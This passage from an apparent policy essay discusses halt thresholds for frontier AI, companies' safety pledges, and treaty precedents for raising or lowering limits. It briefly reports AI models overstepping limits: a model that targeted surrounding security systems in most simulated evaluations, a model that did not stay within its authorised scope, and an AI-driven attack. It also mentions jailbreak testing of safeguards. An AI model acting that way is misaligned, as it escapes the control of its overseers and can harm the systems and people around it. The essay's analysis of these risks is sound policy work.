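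The example of one more generation suggests that this compromise would tempt even states that wouldn't cheat. At the early threshold, a state stopped because continuing would end the agreement, a loss of 5. If the parties raise the limit together, they keep the agreement and avoid that loss. If the two states are also equally likely to win, their strategic gains and losses cancel out. Each state then weighs only a 1% chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of 1, against the ordinary commercial value of better models. Two governments that each put that value at 3 would agree to raise the limit.

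At the late threshold they would refuse to amend it, because the expected loss from catastrophe is 5. But each would still gain by leaving the agreement alone, since the expected prize is 30. On these numbers, everyone signs amendments that gradually weaken an early threshold, while a late one fails because someone leaves.

Supporters of an early threshold can reasonably prefer erosion because it happens in public, needs the rival's consent, and still lets the parties stop at the next level. A late threshold would also face lobbying. By then AI companies would be richer, and they could add a military argument to the commercial one.

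Each harmless step also gives governments a reason to take the next, though a weaker one than it seems. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that none of the next ten generations of models is dangerous. If there is a danger, they think it equally likely to appear at any of the ten. The first step then carries a 5% risk. After three harmless steps, the chance of any danger in the remaining seven has fallen from 50% to 41%, which supports the optimists. But the risk of the very next step has risen to 5.9%, because any danger must now appear in one of seven generations rather than ten. With other starting beliefs, that risk could fall instead, and governments are unlikely to agree on which starting beliefs are right.

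### Anthropic's pledge to pause

No states have yet tried to keep a halt threshold. The nearest evidence comes from AI companies, whose own thresholds are late ones.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set protections for each level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

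Anthropic revised the policy three times in the next two years. The third revision took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before the company released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter protections. It narrowed one part of the security standard for such models, which Anthropic was about to have to meet. The controls no longer had to stop sophisticated thieves among the company's own staff.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that it would no longer pause or delay models that outpaced its safety measures. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) reports that a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" replaced the mandatory halt and that the company now decides whether to continue. The new policy also provides for regular risk reports and outside reviewers.

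Anthropic said it narrowed its safety pledge because competition had intensified, governments hadn't regulated effectively, and the industry hadn't agreed about the risks as Anthropic had hoped. It also argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe, as Shapero (2026) reports in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*.

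That last argument was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic already had rivals, but by 2026 the promise had become harder to keep. Anthropic never announced a pause under the pledge, so the public never saw whether the company would honour it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but he credits it with admitting this openly instead of silently breaking them later. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July.

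In November 2026 Amodei disclosed that, even without the pledge, Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident forced the delay. Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model for research on that model's successors.

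He called six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the delay gave up roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. Investors didn't seem to mind, since WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose almost 16% that day, though possibly for other reasons.

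Amodei also wants a law that would block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. The law would hold every company to something close to the promise Anthropic withdrew. His proposal is consistent with the reasons Anthropic gave in February and suggests that the pledge failed at least partly because it bound only one company.

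### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI had made a similar promise in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI would then "halt further development" until it had specified the safeguards and security controls such a model needs.

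The wording left OpenAI a lot of discretion. An internal group would advise on whether the safeguards were sufficient, and the company's leaders would decide. If a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own. It would have to acknowledge this publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

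OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. It continued developing Astra and paused only the internal work that fell short of new security controls.

Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Part of this slowdown was a response to the Hugging Face attack, which involved a different model. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that monitoring its models would add about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work.

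Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also planned to rewrite the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching the levels in it.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, and in the same announcement judged its safeguards sufficient for release. In expert tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

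OpenAI slowed down, spent money and restricted its product, which is more than many critics of voluntary rules would have predicted. But it never halted Astra's development while officially rating the model Critical. For 25 days it couldn't rule that level out, and by the time it was sure, it had safeguards it considered adequate and had resumed the main training run. In 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. The same kind of doubt about Astra led to stricter controls and a partial pause, but not to the halt set out in the framework.

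The safeguards did improve. In tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also simulated the kind of evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI both produced these results and decided that they were good enough. If a treaty required states to stop until safeguards were adequate, each government would likewise judge its own safeguards, and its rival would have to trust that judgement.

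### The release that OpenAI shelved

A few weeks later OpenAI held to a safety standard even though it meant giving up a planned release. In August it had begun to require stronger evidence, throughout training, that its models behave as intended. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its standards.

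Several circumstances made this easier than a halt would be. OpenAI had evidence that the model had behaved badly. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so OpenAI gave up an upgrade but kept its main product. Politicians and journalists were watching closely after a summer of attacks by AI agents. At an early threshold, a government would probably have no misbehaviour to point to and much less public alarm to support a halt.

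OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models that month. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of this pause as a reason for industry-wide standards. Anthropic had used the same disadvantage to justify dropping its pledge. A company may therefore keep to a threshold for a few months but be unwilling to keep to it alone for years.

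### Europe's postponed duties

A law can bind every company in a market, but legislators can postpone it. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices were due a year later.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, but proposed a delay that November. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The new deadlines are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

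The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready, and some member states hadn't appointed authorities to enforce the rules. It also wanted to reduce costs for European businesses, which worried about falling behind American and Chinese rivals. Similarly, if the inspectors and tests for an early halt weren't ready in time, opponents could present a delay as common sense.

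Still, the legislators changed the dates of the duties without removing them. They kept the obligations on developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which had begun in August 2025, and in the same amendment added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The case is a warning about deadlines more than thresholds, because the rescheduled duties depended on a date rather than on how capable AI had become.

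### Changing a rule alone

A treaty threshold would probably hold longer than a company's promise. Anthropic could drop its pledge without anyone's consent, and the European Union could delay its law without US agreement. A state that has signed a treaty can't raise the limit by itself. It has to persuade the other parties or leave, and if it leaves, its rivals are free to race too. Anthropic's argument that others weren't pausing would also be much weaker if the limit bound everyone.

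A government can loosen a treaty without amending it. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a broader reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which it could test space-based missile defences that earlier administrations had considered forbidden. Moscow objected, as did many senators, and Congress restricted funding for such tests. The Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading in 1993. A limit on training compute would be harder to reinterpret than a phrase such as "dangerous capability".

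The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also limited weapons that nobody had built yet, capping battleships at 35,000 tons. Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal in 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. That year, 1934, the Japanese navy asked for designs for what became the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed. The notice period warned the other powers, but Japan also used it to prepare.

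The naval treaty lasted about 14 years and the missile treaty 30, while Anthropic's pledge lasted 29 months. The comparison is biased toward treaties, because governments sign only those they expect to live with. Still, it suggests that states can keep to a limit on an undeveloped weapon for longer than the few years in which many people expect AI to become dangerous.

### Conditions for raising the limit

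Most treaties are vague about when they should end. Finke looked at eight cases, including nuclear, biological, naval and environmental agreements, and found none that set specific conditions for ending the treaty altogether. They mainly covered withdrawal by a single state. An AI halt would need conditions for ending, since most people who propose one want it to end at some point.

Finke judges possible relaxation conditions on four criteria. A condition is accurate if it reflects whether the risk has really fallen, even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it without making AI safer. It is verifiable if all parties can see when they have met it. It preserves sovereignty if a state can withdraw when its view of AI changes, and it has precedent if earlier treaties used it successfully. The ratings below are his qualitative judgements.

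| Condition for raising or ending the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the limit stays unless everyone agrees | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed term runs out | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States set up a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
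| Safety research and preparedness make enough progress | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

He ranks accuracy first and sovereignty second, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Only progress in safety rates high on accuracy, and it has little precedent.

A fixed term is simple because nobody could dispute the end date, but that date would not depend on whether AI had become safer. Companies that expect no renewal would also use the term to prepare to train on the day it ends. A condition that lifts the limit only after a period without incidents is also fairly easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident. The AI Risk Repository, a public database, counted 370 incidents in 2025, so the parties would also have to agree on which ones matter. A year without incidents under the limit is weak evidence about the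 safety of models above it.

A panel of experts could judge whether safety has improved enough. Finke sees problems with asking it a broad question, such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the limit. Governments might be more or less cautious than the panel, or care more about unemployment than about rogue AI, and they would be reluctant to sign an agreement that let the panel overrule them.

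Narrower questions are easier to answer but also easier to get wrong. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. In a public challenge, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have raised its limit because of a defence that failed in the public challenge.

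Finke proposes agreeing on the restrictions now and on the conditions for lifting them later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose relaxation conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to approve these conditions. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He takes the idea from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states committed themselves to research on the ozone layer before they agreed on any cuts. Unlike the convention, an AI agreement would impose restrictions from the start, by limiting training.

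This design would give the new organisation time to study how safety research goes under a halt, and better tests may become available in the meantime. But if an extension needs everyone's agreement, any state that wants to resume training can end the halt by refusing. If the limit instead stayed until everyone agreed to lift it, the most cautious state could keep it forever, and states that feared this might not sign. At an early threshold, the leading state will probably be the one that wants to leave, so an automatic end favours it.

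Finke would also let a state withdraw after extraordinary events if it gives four months' notice. He bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Almost three-quarters of the 86 agreements in a study he cites have longer notice periods. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, he would leave the withdrawal clause out.

If a state gave four months' notice and left at an early threshold, it would still be far from the danger point when the notice ended, and the others could resume their own training or threaten sanctions. If it left near the danger point, it might need only weeks more to reach it. Leaving is therefore safer at an early threshold, which could make governments more willing both to sign and to leave.

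### Limits that can go down

The parties may also need to lower a limit, for instance because better algorithms let developers do more under it each year. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an encouraging precedent. It first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 its parties agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. They could tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that bound all of them, without ratifying a new treaty.

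An early, modest limit can get stricter, as it did under the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. But the evidence of damage to the ozone layer grew stronger after 1987, chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and no government expected the chemicals to bring it a strategic advantage. AI has no obvious substitute for larger training runs, and evidence of what those runs can do would make them more attractive.

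A two-thirds vote also means little when the agreement depends on two countries. If both must consent to every change, either can block a lower limit by doing nothing, and the agreement gets weaker each year as algorithms improve. The parties could instead agree in advance on a schedule that lowers the limit every year unless both vote to keep it. A country that wanted a looser limit would then need the other's consent.

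OpenAI's recent proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), points in the other direction. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before going further, starting with reliable monitoring of a model's behaviour. Anews reports that the limits could change as safeguards improve and as human capabilities grow. Improved safeguards would be an accurate condition in Finke's sense if somebody independent checked them. Human capabilities are a riskier condition, because if OpenAI counts what people can do with AI's help, better AI would raise the limit that is supposed to contain it.

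Any rule for revising the threshold has to let governments correct a mistake without letting them argue the limit away. One safeguard is to leave the model that triggered the halt out of the decision. In the earlier testing example, 98% of systems at the early threshold were safe, so a rule that raised the limit whenever the triggering model proved harmless would raise it almost every time. Even if evaluators judged each model correctly, the threshold would be gone within a few years. A rule based on whether people could now control the next few generations of models would avoid this, but it would require a forecast, and evaluators are already unsure what present models can do.

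A government that disliked the forecast could call it guesswork and would be partly right. A schedule of automatic cuts avoids that argument because it needs no forecast once it is in place. But if the negotiators misjudged the pace of progress and made the cuts too steep, the treaty would forbid more ordinary work every year, giving a state that wanted to leave a better excuse.
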